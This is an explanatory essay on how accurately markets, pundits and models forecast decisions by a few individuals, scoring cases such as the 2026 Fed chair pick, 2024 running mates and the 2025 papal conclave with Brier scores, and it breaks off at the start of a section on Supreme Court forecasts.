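# How accurately can anyone forecast decisions that rest on a few powerful individuals?

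## What does it mean to forecast a decision made by a few people?

On June 18, 2025, President Donald Trump told reporters that nobody knew whether he would order American strikes on Iran's nuclear program (Madhani, *'Nobody knows what I'm going to do,' Trump says on Iran*, 2025). The next day he promised a decision "within the next two weeks," and 48 hours later B-2 bombers were in Iranian airspace (Axios, *It was a headfake*, 2025). Traders on prediction markets had put the chance of strikes that week at 58% (Council on Foreign Relations, cited in Asterisk, 2026).

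Forecasting a decision made by a few people means putting a probability on what the decider, the person or small group whose choice settles the outcome, will do. Deciders include presidents, governors, judges, central bankers and chief executives, and their choices determine who runs a ministry, whether a bill becomes law and whether a war widens. Traders, intelligence analysts, newspaper columnists and academic modelers all try to anticipate these choices. Many people assume that one person's choice is harder to predict than the votes of millions. Testing that assumption requires numerical forecasts and a fair way to score them.

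### Who decides, and what

Decision-makers differ in how many other people's support they need. A president who orders an air strike acts almost alone. The head of an institution may need others' approval, as when a president needs the Senate to confirm a cabinet secretary or a chief executive has to satisfy a board. In a small voting body, such as a supreme court, an interest-rate committee or the conclave of cardinals that elected a pope in 2025, no member decides alone, so the forecaster has to estimate how the members will vote.

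Pollsters can sample an electorate, and one voter's change of mind almost never alters the result. With a single decision-maker, there is no group to sample, and that person can reverse course overnight or deceive the people watching. For example, one of Trump's advisers told Axios that the two-week deadline had been a "headfake."

Most of the measured record covers three kinds of decision: appointments, vetoes and executive actions. An appointment is a choice of one name out of many, sometimes from a list that outsiders have never seen. A veto is a yes-or-no choice about a public text, usually with a legal deadline. Often the executive or advisers first say publicly that a bill will or may be vetoed, which is called a veto threat. Executive actions, such as strikes, pardons and tariffs, leave the decider the most freedom, because he chooses what to do and when, as well as whether to act.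 Governors and presidents have dealt with thousands of bills, so forecasters have many more past cases to count for vetoes than for strikes on nuclear sites, which are very rare.

A forecaster also has to consider whether the decision has been made yet. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, written for his colleagues at the CIA, separates facts about a foreign government that are knowable but hidden from those no one alive can know, because the government may not have made up its mind. The distinction matters because better information can reveal a decision only after it has been made. The Iran case is hard to place even in hindsight. Trump said publicly, "I may do it, I may not do it," as quoted in WABE's *'Nobody knows'*, while a second adviser told Axios that Trump already knew what he wanted to do. Axios also reported that he remained open to calling off the mission if diplomacy offered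 a way out.

### How opinions become probabilities

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks a strike has a 70% chance expects to gain 12 cents by buying at 58 cents, which pushes the price up, while someone who thinks the chance is 40% sells, which pushes it down. People commonly read the price as a probability, so 58 cents means 58%. Polymarket, one of the two large exchanges, displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, so it shows 37% when a buyer offers 34 cents and a seller asks for 40. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, it shows the price of the last trade instead, which may be old if few people are trading.

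Economists have disagreed about whether this reading is valid. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) considers traders who have fixed budgets and care only about their expected gain. Each trader stakes everything on one side, and if budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders whose own probability is higher than the price. The average belief can then lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p², where p is the price. In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal by the following June cost 75 cents. Under Manski's assumptions, the average belief could have been anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

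Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered that real traders are cautious and stake more the further the price is from their own estimate of the probability. In their simplest model, the price equals the traders' average estimate, weighted by wealth. Under other assumptions about caution, and with moderate disagreement among traders, the price was usually within about a percentage point of the average estimate. The difference was generally very small for prices between 20 and 80 cents and largest near zero and one dollar. Reading the price as a probability is therefore reasonable for a 58-cent contract but less reliable for a 2-cent one.

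Traders can be wrong even when a market price measures their beliefs perfectly. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) compared 353 million trades on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi with what later happened. On Kalshi, political contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time, and weather contracts at the same price about 69%. Political prices were too close to 50%, which researchers express as a recalibration slope above 1. Le's political category mixes elections with government policy, so the same slope may not apply to one leader's decisions.

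In a forecasting poll, participants state probabilities directly instead of trading. An algorithm combines their forecasts, and each participant later receives a score. If one forecaster says 40% and another 10%, a plain average gives 25%. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared polls and markets run side by side in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The two methods were about equally accurate. The choice of participants mattered more. Small groups of superforecasters, roughly the top 2% by earlier accuracy, beat much larger groups of ordinary forecasters in both polls and markets.

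Pundits mostly state their forecasts in words rather than probabilities, and for a long time intelligence services did the same. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility." A State Department official asked Sherman Kent what odds this meant and was startled when he said 65%, having assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Wark later surveyed analysts for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they broadly agreed on "probable" but disagreed about much else. Kent proposed fixed meanings, such as about 75% for "probable" and about 93% for "almost certain," but many colleagues resisted.

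No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951. Whether the estimate was good depends entirely on what probability a reader assigns to the phrase, and that would also be true if an invasion had happened. A columnist who writes that a president "could well" strike is similarly hard to prove wrong.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for numerical forecasts comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, introduced it. The Brier score of a single forecast is

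(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the gap penalizes confident errors heavily. If the 1951 board had written 20%, it would have scored 0.04, and if it had written 80%, it would have scored 0.64. Brier's version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain," which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2. Atanasov and colleagues also use that scale, so their scores need to be halved before they are compared with scores from the formula that counts only one gap.

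A score means little without a bar to clear. The obvious bar is the base rate, which is how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose the event happens in a fraction r of cases and a forecaster states r every time. In the fraction r where it happens the score is (1 − r)², and in the remaining 1 − r it is r². The average is

r(1 − r)² + (1 − r)r² = r(1 − r)

In Brier's example it rained on 3 days out of 10, so a forecaster who said 30% every day would score 0.21. One who said 20% every day would score 0.22, because a constant forecast q adds a penalty of (q − r)², where r is the observed frequency of rain. Neither forecaster distinguishes wet days from dry ones, which is necessary to score below 0.21.

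The score a forecaster has to beat depends on how often the answer is "yes". When ten people are in the running for a post and each has a separate contract, exactly one contract pays if one of the ten gets the job. Giving every candidate a 10% chance then gives a Brier score of 0.09, which is much better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time but takes no knowledge of the candidates. By Le's count, 40% of political contracts on Kalshi and 31% of those on Polymarket ended in "yes", so the scores to beat there are about 0.24 and 0.21.

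Difficulty also varies within a single election. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), the average daily score for the 2024 presidential race was 0.166 on Polymarket and 0.185 on Kalshi. Both exchanges scored about 0.04 across 56 state and district contracts, many of them for races where few people doubted the result. We therefore learn little about who is the better forecaster by comparing one person's score on vetoes with another's on elections, unless we compare each score with a baseline for the same questions.

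Choosing comparable cases takes judgment. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a text on intelligence analysis, notes that analysts see many events as so unique that history seems irrelevant. A forecaster estimating the chance of a strike on Iran could look at all presidential threats of force, only this president's threats, or only ultimatums with a deadline, and the share carried out may differ for each group.

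Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier's paper includes a series of 85 rain forecasts that were poorly calibrated. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained only half the time.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still be nearly useless. If a governor receives 100 bills and vetoes 20, a forecaster who gives every bill a 20% chance of a veto is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16 (lower is better), but she doesn't help anyone with a stake in a particular bill. Suppose a second forecaster gives 20 of the bills an 80% chance, and the governor vetoes 16 of them. She gives the other 80 bills a 5% chance, and he vetoes 4. She is equally well calibrated but scores 0.07. Brier made the same point about weather forecasts and added that the most useful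 ones are generally those near 0 or 100%.

### Why remembered surprises mislead

A 2% forecast can be sound even when the decider does what forecasters thought unlikely. The forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1, but events with a true probability of 2% happen on average once in 50 tries, and among 100 unrelated ones there is about an 87% chance that at least one occurs. Fifty such forecasts with a single hit average 0.0196, which equals r(1 − r) for a base rate r of 2%. The surprise would count more against the forecaster if a rival had said 20% beforehand, but even then a handful of other questions could reverse their ranking.

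*The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) gives the example of contracts priced at 8 cents. If eight in a hundred pay out, the price was right, so one winner doesn't show that it was wrong. The paper also found that people who bought political contracts on Polymarket below 10 cents and held them to the end lost 46 cents per dollar, or 16 cents when every contract counts equally. Weighted by the number of contracts bought, these outcomes happened only about half as often as their prices implied, which is evidence against the impression that political longshots often win.

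*Biases in Estimating Probabilities* explains that the easier a scenario is to picture, the more likely it seems. A shock appointment or a sudden strike is easy to picture for years afterward, but people forget the many times a governor signed a bill as expected. A list of famous cases therefore contains far too many surprises, and nobody can work out an error rate from it, because the unsurprising cases are missing from the denominator.

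People also misremember their own forecasts. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes an experiment in which 119 people estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. When asked later to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving higher odds than they actually had to the outcomes that occurred. The distortion was stronger after three to six months than after two weeks. A pundit's memory of having predicted an event is therefore poor evidence, so only forecasts recorded before the event can be counted.

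Judging forecasts by single cases harms the institutions that make them. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) observe that intelligence agencies have to predict things that may be inherently unpredictable and are then blamed when they miss. Tetlock and Mellers argue for measures of accuracy that rival political camps accept in advance.

### The date of the forecast

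Accuracy also depends on when the forecast is made. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes a contract on whether John Poindexter, an official at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would be out of his job by the end of August 2003. Early trading implied a 40% chance. On July 31, the price jumped to about 80 within minutes of reports citing Pentagon insiders, then drifted back toward 50 during August. On August 12, Poindexter submitted a letter of resignation and the price closed at 96. Scored against his departure that month, the market's squared error is 0.36, 0.04, 0.25 or 0.002, depending on the day. The last error is so small mainly because he had already submitted his resignation.

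Researchers differ on which days' forecasts to score. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* averages the scores from every day on which a contract traded. Asterisk's analysis uses the price 7, 30 and 90 days before a market settles. The second method suits elections, whose dates are known in advance, better than decisions whose timing a leader chooses. A contract on a military strike settles soon after the strike or, if none happens, when the contract's deadline passes, so forecasters may be unable to tell at the time that settlement is seven days away.

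## How well do markets and pundits predict whom a leader will appoint?

In early December 2025, traders were nearly certain that President Trump would nominate Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser, as the next chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Hassett's price on the exchange ForecastEx was 90% on December 3. The price of Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, was 9% on December 9 (Torres, *Next Fed Chair*, 2025). Trump nominated Warsh on January 30. Several exchanges ran contracts on the choice for months, and reporters recorded the news behind most of the large price moves, so the case shows in unusual detail what forecasters learn about an appointment and when they learn it.

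### The search for a Federal Reserve chair

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the search. It narrowed from 11 candidates to four, according to Cross in *Trump Taps Kevin Warsh for Fed Chair as Markets React*: Hassett, Warsh, sitting Fed governor Christopher Waller, and Rick Rieder, an executive at the investment firm BlackRock. Warsh had also been a finalist in 2017, when Trump chose Jerome Powell.

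Warsh was a serious contender from the start. His price on Kalshi reached 58% in May 2025, according to Santiago (2026), who writes for the exchange's news site. In August, Kalshi traders gave him a 29% chance and Hassett 48%, as Fox Business reported in *Prediction market traders bet 'the Kevins' are Trump's Fed chair picks*. By December 3, his price had fallen to 11%.

Warsh's recovery began on December 10, when his ForecastEx price rose from 9% to 16%. Torres's *Hassett's Lead Narrows as President Trump Begins Interviews with Warsh* (2025) attributes the rise to news of the final interviews. Trump met Warsh that day and pressed him on whether he would support interest-rate cuts. On December 12, Trump told the *Wall Street Journal* that Warsh was at the top of his list, but added that "the two Kevins are great." CNBC then reported that people close to Trump were resisting Hassett because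 they thought he was too close to the president. On December 15, Warsh passed Hassett on Kalshi, 47% to 41%, according to Ma's *Kevin vs. Kevin* (2025).

Warsh fell as low as 24% on Christmas Day, and Hassett was the favorite again on January 2. On January 16, Trump told Hassett in front of a White House audience, "I actually want to keep you where you are." Hassett dropped to 18%, and Warsh climbed to 60%.

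Five days later, Trump called Rieder "very impressive" in a CNBC interview and said the field was "down to maybe one." Rieder's price on Kalshi rose to 33%, about double its level at the start of the week, while Warsh's fell to 45%, as Cox reported in *Rieder Odds Rising For Fed Chair* (2026). Rieder soon overtook Warsh. Benzinga's *Rick Rieder Emerges As Front-Runner In Fed Chair Race* gives Polymarket prices of about 55% for Rieder and 31% for Warsh. On January 26, Kalshi traders had them at 48% and 32%. investingLive's *What are the betting odds for various Federal Reserve chairman candidates* (2026) noted no real leaks in Rieder's favor and said nearly all the excitement came from one meeting and Trump's brief compliment.

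On Thursday, January 29, Warsh went to the White House. That evening Trump told reporters that he would announce his choice in the morning and that many people thought it was someone who "could have been there a few years ago." Mattingly reported in *Trump expected to nominate Kevin Warsh for Federal Reserve chair* that officials were already preparing for Warsh. His price on Kalshi rose from 31% to 81% that evening. On Polymarket it rose from 39% to 93% within the day, according to The Block's *Kevin Warsh odds jump to 93% on Polymarket* (2026).

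The Brier score of the Warsh forecast at each date is (1 − p)², because the event happened:

| Date | Exchange | Warsh's price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (high) | Kalshi | 58% | 0.18 |
| August 2025 | Kalshi | 29% | 0.50 |
| December 3 | Kalshi | 11% | 0.79 |
| December 9 | ForecastEx | 9% | 0.83 |
| December 15 | Kalshi | 47% | 0.28 |
| December 25 (low) | Kalshi | 24% | 0.58 |
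| January 16 (high) | Kalshi | 60% | 0.16 |
| January 22 | Kalshi | 45% | 0.30 |
| January 26 | Kalshi | 32% | 0.46 |
| January 29, before the jump | Kalshi | 31% | 0.48 |
| January 29, evening | Kalshi | 81% | 0.04 |
| January 30, morning | Kalshi | 98.5% | 0.0002 |

Giving each of the original 11 candidates an equal chance would have scored 0.83 on Warsh, the same as ForecastEx traders scored on December 9. Equal odds on the four finalists would have scored 0.56. Hours before the news broke, Kalshi traders were doing only slightly better than that, and the forecast was worse than it had been eight months earlier. Axios' *Trump expected to announce Warsh as Fed pick* (2026) reported that more than $300 million was wagered on Polymarket, so a lack of money at stake doesn't explain the error.

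Scoring only the winner's contract leaves out how much confidence traders placed in the losers. If we add up the squared gaps for every candidate, equal odds on four finalists give

0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

On the same scale, Kalshi's prices for the leading candidates score about 1.45 on December 3, 0.45 on December 15, 0.22 on January 16 (when Warsh settled at 58%) and 0.69 on January 26. The other candidates could add at most 0.04 to each score, provided the prices summed to 100%. So traders had a good forecast in mid-January but lost most of their advantage over equal odds within ten days, largely because Trump had praised someone else.

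The exchanges also disagreed. On January 28, ForecastEx had Warsh at 30%, Rieder at 20% and Waller at 10%. It publishes the highest bid, and no other candidate was in double digits, so these prices probably understate what its traders believed. Torres, in *Rick Rieder for Fed Chair Is Undervalued at 20%* (2026), recommended buying Rieder at that price because other exchanges had him higher. The writer at investingLive thought the enthusiasm for Rieder was overdone and still favored Warsh. That writer was right about Warsh, but we can't tell from one result whether 20% was too low for Rieder.

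People inside the administration also struggled to predict the choice. Raw Story's *Trump's Fed pick mocked as ‘used car salesman’ by president's own administration* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that senior officials privately called Warsh "finished" while he was campaigning for the job. Several officials told Mattingly that Trump had changed his mind more than once. If so, Trump may not have made a settled decision in December that anyone could leak, and Hassett may have been his choice that week. In that case, traders who gave Hassett a 90% chance were right about Trump's preference but too confident that it would last through two more months of interviews, lobbying and television appearances.

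At least one clue stayed hidden until the choice was nearly public, when Mattingly reported that Trump had remarked privately after the December interview that Warsh "looked the part." Traders predicted the timing better. On January 16 they put the chance of a nomination before February 1 at 72%.

### Running mates

Unlike a conclave of cardinals, a presidential nominee chooses a running mate alone, from a short list and by a public deadline. In the summer of 2024, Vice President Kamala Harris had about two weeks to choose. The Council on Foreign Relations (2024) listed six likely men, so a random guess from that list had about a 17% chance of being right.

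On July 30, Polymarket traders gave Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona a 36% chance of becoming Harris's running mate, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania 33% and Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota 17% (Rowe, *Harris most likely to pick Kelly, says Polymarket*, 2024). Walz's price was therefore no better than chance. The next day, the Harris campaign confirmed that she and her running mate would first appear together in Philadelphia, in Shapiro's state, and Kelly said he planned to spend the following week in Arizona. Shapiro's chance jumped to 66% in an index that combined four betting exchanges, according to the financial news service MNI (2024).

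That clue misled people. On August 5, the day before the announcement, Polymarket traders put Shapiro at 68% and Walz at 23%, and prices on the rival exchange PredictIt were nearly the same, as CoinDesk reported in *Harris Likely to Pick Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro for Veep, Prediction Markets Say* (2024). Harris chose Walz. Polymarket's 23% for Walz scores 0.59, a little better than the 0.69 from equal odds on six names. But over the whole field, Polymarket's prices score about 1.06, worse than the 0.83 for equal odds, because traders had given Shapiro such a high probability.

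Walz's price started to rise overnight, and by early morning on August 6 it had reached 41.5% in the combined index, compared with 54.1% for Shapiro. MNI's *MN Gov. Walz Spikes In Dem VP Betting Market Odds* (2024) suggested that a video on social media was the reason. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, a Minneapolis reporter then posted about unusual activity at Walz's home, and within fifteen minutes his price on Polymarket rose from 37% to 73%. Traders had him as the favorite 18 minutes before CNN confirmed the choice.

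Pundits mostly expected the same people as the traders did. *Harris's VP Choice* (Kondik and Coleman, 2024) named Shapiro and Kelly as the leading contenders. But the University of Dayton (2024) credits its political scientist Christopher Devine with picking both of that year's running mates, as well as Harris in 2020. His record is impressive, but it could be luck, because many people publish such picks and employers are more likely to publicize the correct ones. If 30 commentators each had a one-in-three chance every time, we would expect about one of them to get all three right.

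Senator JD Vance, Donald Trump's choice in July 2024, was easier to predict. By Rowe's account, Polymarket gave him a 68% chance the day before the announcement, which scores 0.10. Traders were equally confident in Vance and Shapiro just before each decision, and were right only about Vance. Candidates priced at 68% should be passed over about a third of the time, so one miss in two is not evidence of bad calibration.

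The best-known miss is John McCain's choice of Sarah Palin, the governor of Alaska, as his running mate in 2008. The Princeton Election Consortium (2008), a poll-analysis site, followed the trading on Intrade, then the main political exchange. Mitt Romney was the favorite on Thursday, August 28, but that evening traders suddenly bid up Governor Tim Pawlenty of Minnesota. At 7 the next morning, traders gave Palin a 50% chance, and by 9:05 they gave her 80%. A television program had reported that a private jet had flown from Anchorage to an airport near Dayton, Ohio, close to where McCain was about to announce his choice.

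Computational Complexity's *I would bet on INTRADE that INTRADE will do badly picking VP* (2008) recalls a pundit who noticed that Romney's price had spiked the day before, reasoned that insiders must know something, and predicted Romney. The post predicts that Intrade will keep doing badly on running mates.

Markets look more accurate across a wider set of vice-presidential picks. Favorites on the exchanges included Joe Biden in 2008, as the Princeton Election Consortium noted at the time, and Tim Kaine in 2016, according to Pasquines' *Political prediction markets predict VP choices* (2016). In 2020, PredictIt traders favored Harris from a field of six, according to Luckbox's *Biden's VP*. With Vance, that makes four correct favorites and two misses, Palin and Walz. This count omits Paul Ryan in 2012 and Mike Pence in 2016. Even if the favorites were wrong both times, four out of eight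 would be far better than random picks from six names, which would be right about once in eight tries.

This tally also conflicts with a columnist's claim in the Cook Political Report (2020) that 99 percent of running-mate speculation turns out to be wrong. He may be closer to right about early speculation. Earlier in 2016, PredictIt traders favored Julián Castro for the Democrats and John Kasich for the Republicans, according to ATTN:'s *Here's Who Gamblers Say Will Be Our Next Vice President*, and neither was chosen. The dates behind the six favorites also vary, so the tally gives only a rough idea of accuracy at any set time before the decision.

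### Statistical models of the choice

Political scientists have tried to explain running-mate choices from the traits of the finalists. They start with the people a nominee seriously considered and give each a score, which is a weighted sum of traits such as age or the size of the home state. The model turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is finalist i's score, and the sum runs over everyone in the pool. Six identical finalists each have a 17% chance. If one has a trait that adds 1 to their score, their chance rises to 2.72 / (2.72 + 5), or 35%. A computer finds the weights that make the actual choices as likely as possible.

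Sigelman and Wahlbeck, in *The “Veepstakes”* (1997), applied this method to 22 choices from 1940 onward and 127 serious contenders. That is nearly six per choice, so someone picking at random would be right about 17% of the time, or roughly four times out of 22. A useful model has to do clearly better. They found that the main influences were the size of the running mate's state, whether he had been a rival for the nomination, and the balance of ages on the ticket.

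Later studies disagree on what matters. Berntsen, in *The Veepstakes* (2009), compared three theories on choices of running mate from 1940 to 2008. Nominees tended to choose people from populous states before 1976, but not later. They also avoided former rivals and favored ambitious people who got a lot of media coverage. A newer model by the political scientists Park and Baumgartner covers 24 contested choices from 1960 to 2020. East Carolina University's *Drs. Park & Baumgartner* lists the traits that seemed to matter: years in national office, media exposure, racial or gender diversity, youth and not having been a rival.

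Even the shared finding about rivals fits recent cases only loosely, since both Biden in 2008 and Harris in 2020 had run against the nominee who picked them. The 2024 choices are a fairer test than the ones used to set the weights, because they were made after all these data ended. State size would have favored Shapiro, since Pennsylvania has more than twice the population of Minnesota. National experience would have favored Walz over Shapiro, because Walz had spent twelve years in Congress and Shapiro none. On the Republican side, experience would have favored Marco Rubio, a senator since 2011, over Vance, a senator only since 2023, while youth would have favored Vance. With several traits and only two dozen choices, researchers can fit the past fairly well without having found a rule that applies to the next nominee.

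Hit rates from these models also reflect an easier task than the one traders faced in August 2008, because a researcher who lists the finalists after the event always includes the winner. A forecaster working beforehand might have left out Palin, and a model gives no chance to anyone outside its list.

### How late the useful news comes

Lining up the prices by the time remaining makes the pattern clearer. All of them are for the person who got the job.

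| Choice | About a week before | The day before | Final hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palin, 2008 | not reported | behind Romney | 80% |
| Vance, 2024 | not reported | 68% | not reported |
| Walz, 2024 | 17% | 23% | 73% |
| Warsh, 2026 | 45% | 31% | 81% |

In three of the four cases, traders gave the eventual choice less than a 50% chance as late as the day before the announcement, although they had given Warsh 60% two weeks earlier. They then changed their minds mostly because of evidence that an announcement was being prepared, such as a flight from Alaska, activity outside a governor's house or White House staff getting ready for a named person. Such preparations usually begin after the leader has chosen. Some late buyers may also have had inside knowledge.

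Earlier, traders had to rely on public remarks, reports of interviews and travel plans. A leader who is still comparing candidates can sincerely praise several of them, and Trump praised Hassett, Warsh and Rieder in less than two months. He may also enjoy keeping people guessing. Fortune (2026) called the search for a Fed chair "extended and unusually public," so traders had many such remarks to react to. The remark about keeping Hassett in his post was more useful than the compliments because it nearly ruled him out. But it left three finalists, and the traders who moved to Warsh on January 16 had mostly moved away from him by January 26.

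A market price of 81% on the final evening comes too late to be much help to a bank that has to plan for a new Fed chair's interest-rate policy. The price of 45% a week earlier is a better guide to what a market can offer. At that point, traders considered Warsh the most likely choice but still thought there was a more than even chance that it would be someone else.

Four famous choices are weak evidence about ordinary appointments. Presidents fill more than a thousand posts that need Senate confirmation, and most of those posts never have a prediction market. Supreme Court and cabinet nominations get more attention, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of market prices with outcomes for either group. Such a comparison would need to include the nominees everyone expected.

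Traders now also bet on who will leave. After correctly favoring the Democrats to win both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, many turned to a Polymarket contract on the next cabinet departure. Grigera Naón reported in *Prediction markets had a great election night* (2026) that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was the favorite, followed by Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Marco Rubio, now secretary of state. Departures are in one way harder to forecast than appointments. The president can dismiss an official or the official can resign, so a forecaster has to anticipate two people's decisions, often with no date by which either must act.

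## Can the votes of small bodies be predicted?

Forecasting the decision of a court or committee means predicting several people instead of one, but the forecaster may have a record of how each of them voted before. Cardinals elect a pope every decade or so and then burn the ballots. The nine justices of the US Supreme Court decide about 60 to 90 cases a year and publish their votes and reasons. Central bankers set interest rates at scheduled meetings, and many of them say in speeches beforehand what they are inclined to do.

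### The conclave of 2025

On May 7, 2025, 133 cardinals shut themselves in the Sistine Chapel to choose a successor to Pope Francis. The winner needed two-thirds of the votes, or 89. Cardinals in a conclave vote up to four times a day, and anyone who reveals what happened risks excommunication. On May 8 they elected Robert Prevost, an American who took the name Leo XIV.

Few traders had expected Prevost to become pope. CoinDesk's *Bettors Lose Millions Predicting the New Pope as Polymarket Edge Fizzles Out* gives Polymarket prices of 28% for Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, 20% for Luis Antonio Tagle of the Philippines and about 1% for Prevost. Kalshi traders also had Prevost at only 1 or 2%, according to CNN. Parolin's price jumped when white smoke appeared, presumably because traders took a quick decision as good news for the favorite.

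Election forecaster Nate Silver argues in *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?* that conclaves lack nearly everything that makes prediction markets accurate. These markets do well when traders know the subject, professionals with plenty of capital correct bad prices, statistical models help, and the event recurs often enough for people to learn from their errors. It also helps if some traders have local or inside knowledge. Silver, who consults for Polymarket, notes that about $30 million was bet there on the papal election, but he doubts that the typical bettor knew much about the Church. He thinks bettors followed the press while the press followed the odds, with everyone assuming that someone else knew something.

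A leading Polymarket trader known as Domer also told his followers that Parolin and Tagle were priced far too high because they were famous. The economist Eric Zitzewitz told CNN that he expected conclave markets to be among the least well calibrated, since conclaves happen only once every decade or two and cardinals don't write tell-all memoirs.

Prevost's low price alone doesn't prove any of this. Silver himself notes that outcomes with a 1% or 2% chance sometimes happen, particularly when there are dozens of plausible candidates. Parolin and Tagle together stood at 48%, so traders thought it slightly more likely than not that the cardinals would choose someone else. If 40 other men had shared the remaining 52% equally, a contract on each would have cost about 1.3 cents. If all 133 electors had been equally likely to win, Prevost's chance would have been 0.75%, which is less than the market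 gave him.

Across all candidates, Polymarket's prices score about 1.10, slightly worse than the 0.99 for equal odds on every elector. But if the two favorites' prices of 28% and 20% were well calibrated, someone else would win about half the time, so one conclave can't show whether Parolin was overpriced.

Earlier conclaves add a little evidence. According to The Conversation, bankers in Rome made Cardinal Piccolomini the clear favorite in 1503, and he won. Joseph Ratzinger was the favorite in 2005 and also won, but Jorge Bergoglio, who became Pope Francis in 2013, had started at 55 to 1. Bettors' favorites have won one of the last three conclaves. Paton and Vaughan Williams (2015) studied the 2013 odds in *Forecasting the Outcome of Closed-Door Decisions* and found that the market generally failed to absorb new public information. This finding supports Silver's argument better than Prevost's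 price does, because it concerns how bettors reacted to news rather than whether a single longshot won.

One later account of the voting suggests that bettors underestimated Prevost's early support. The Vatican journalist Gerard O'Connell writes that more than 30 men received votes on the first ballot, but only Péter Erdő of Hungary, Prevost and Parolin got between 20 and 30 each. Prevost won on the fourth ballot with 108 votes, according to KION, a California news station that reported on O'Connell's book. The Daily Beast's *Secret Conclave Exposé Reveals Who Almost Beat Leo* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that gave Parolin more than 40 votes in the first round. On either count, traders were right to consider Parolin a serious contender. But if O'Connell is correct, Prevost started with about as much support as Parolin, while his price in the betting markets was a small fraction of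 Parolin's.

Some of the reasons were already public. The National Catholic Reporter reports that an article about Francis's declining trust in Parolin circulated among Latin American cardinals, who had assumed that Parolin was the late pope's choice. Tagle also lost supporters over a video of him singing John Lennon's "Imagine", according to O'Connell's sources. A bettor could have watched the video but would also have needed to know how the cardinals felt about it.

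### A network map of the cardinals

One academic study put Prevost at the top of a list before the result. *In the Network of the Conclave* (Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, 2025) mapped the ties among cardinals who had held senior posts in the same Vatican bodies or had taken part in one another's consecration as bishops, and added friendships that journalists had reported. The three researchers, from Bocconi University in Milan, released their results on May 7, and the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* printed them on the morning of May 8, hours before the white smoke.

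They published three separate rankings. The first, which they called status, gives a cardinal a high score if his contacts have high scores themselves:

xᵢ = (1/λ) Σ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is cardinal i's score, the sum runs over everyone connected to him, and λ is a constant that keeps the scores in scale. The definition is circular, but Scientific American's *The Math That Predicted the New Pope* explains how to solve it by repetition. Everyone starts with a score of 1. In each round, each person's score becomes the sum of their contacts' scores, divided by the largest score in the network, until the scores stop changing. A few ties to central figures can therefore raise a score more than many ties to obscure ones.

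The researchers ranked cardinals for information control by how often each lay on the shortest path between two others in the network. For coalition building, they combined how close-knit a cardinal's group was, how many ties he had and how well he was connected to other groups. They also adjusted for age, using the average age of popes elected since 1800.

*In the Network of the Conclave* ranked Prevost first for status but outside the top five on its other two lists, according to an article by Orlando on the university's website. Anders Arborelius of Sweden led for information control and Tagle for coalition building, and the study would have looked just as prescient if the cardinals had elected either man. The three top-five lists included 14 different men.

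The researchers were not making a forecast. They gave no probabilities and no overall ranking, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. "We do not claim to predict the outcome of the Conclave," Soda told Orlando, and the researchers describe their paper as descriptive. Its main analysis uses a larger network of 188 cardinals. Prevost ranks near the top of that network on the other two measures as well, but the researchers published those rankings after the election.

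There are other reasons to doubt that status predicts popes. Orlando writes that Francis was on the margins of the network when the cardinals chose him in 2013, so the method would have missed him. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Who will be the new pope based on the game theory model?* (2025) reports on another academic model, which appeared the day Prevost won and pointed to three other men. Several groups of scholars published lists, so it isn't very surprising that one had the right man at the top.

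### The Supreme Court and a very simple rule

Researchers can test forecasts of the Supreme Court much more thoroughly, but those forecasts have to beat the simple rule of always predicting that the Court will reverse the lower court. The Court takes a case if four justices want it, and they mostly pick cases that they suspect a lower court got wrong. The rule is therefore usually right, and it was right in 63% of cases over the 35 terms up to 2015.

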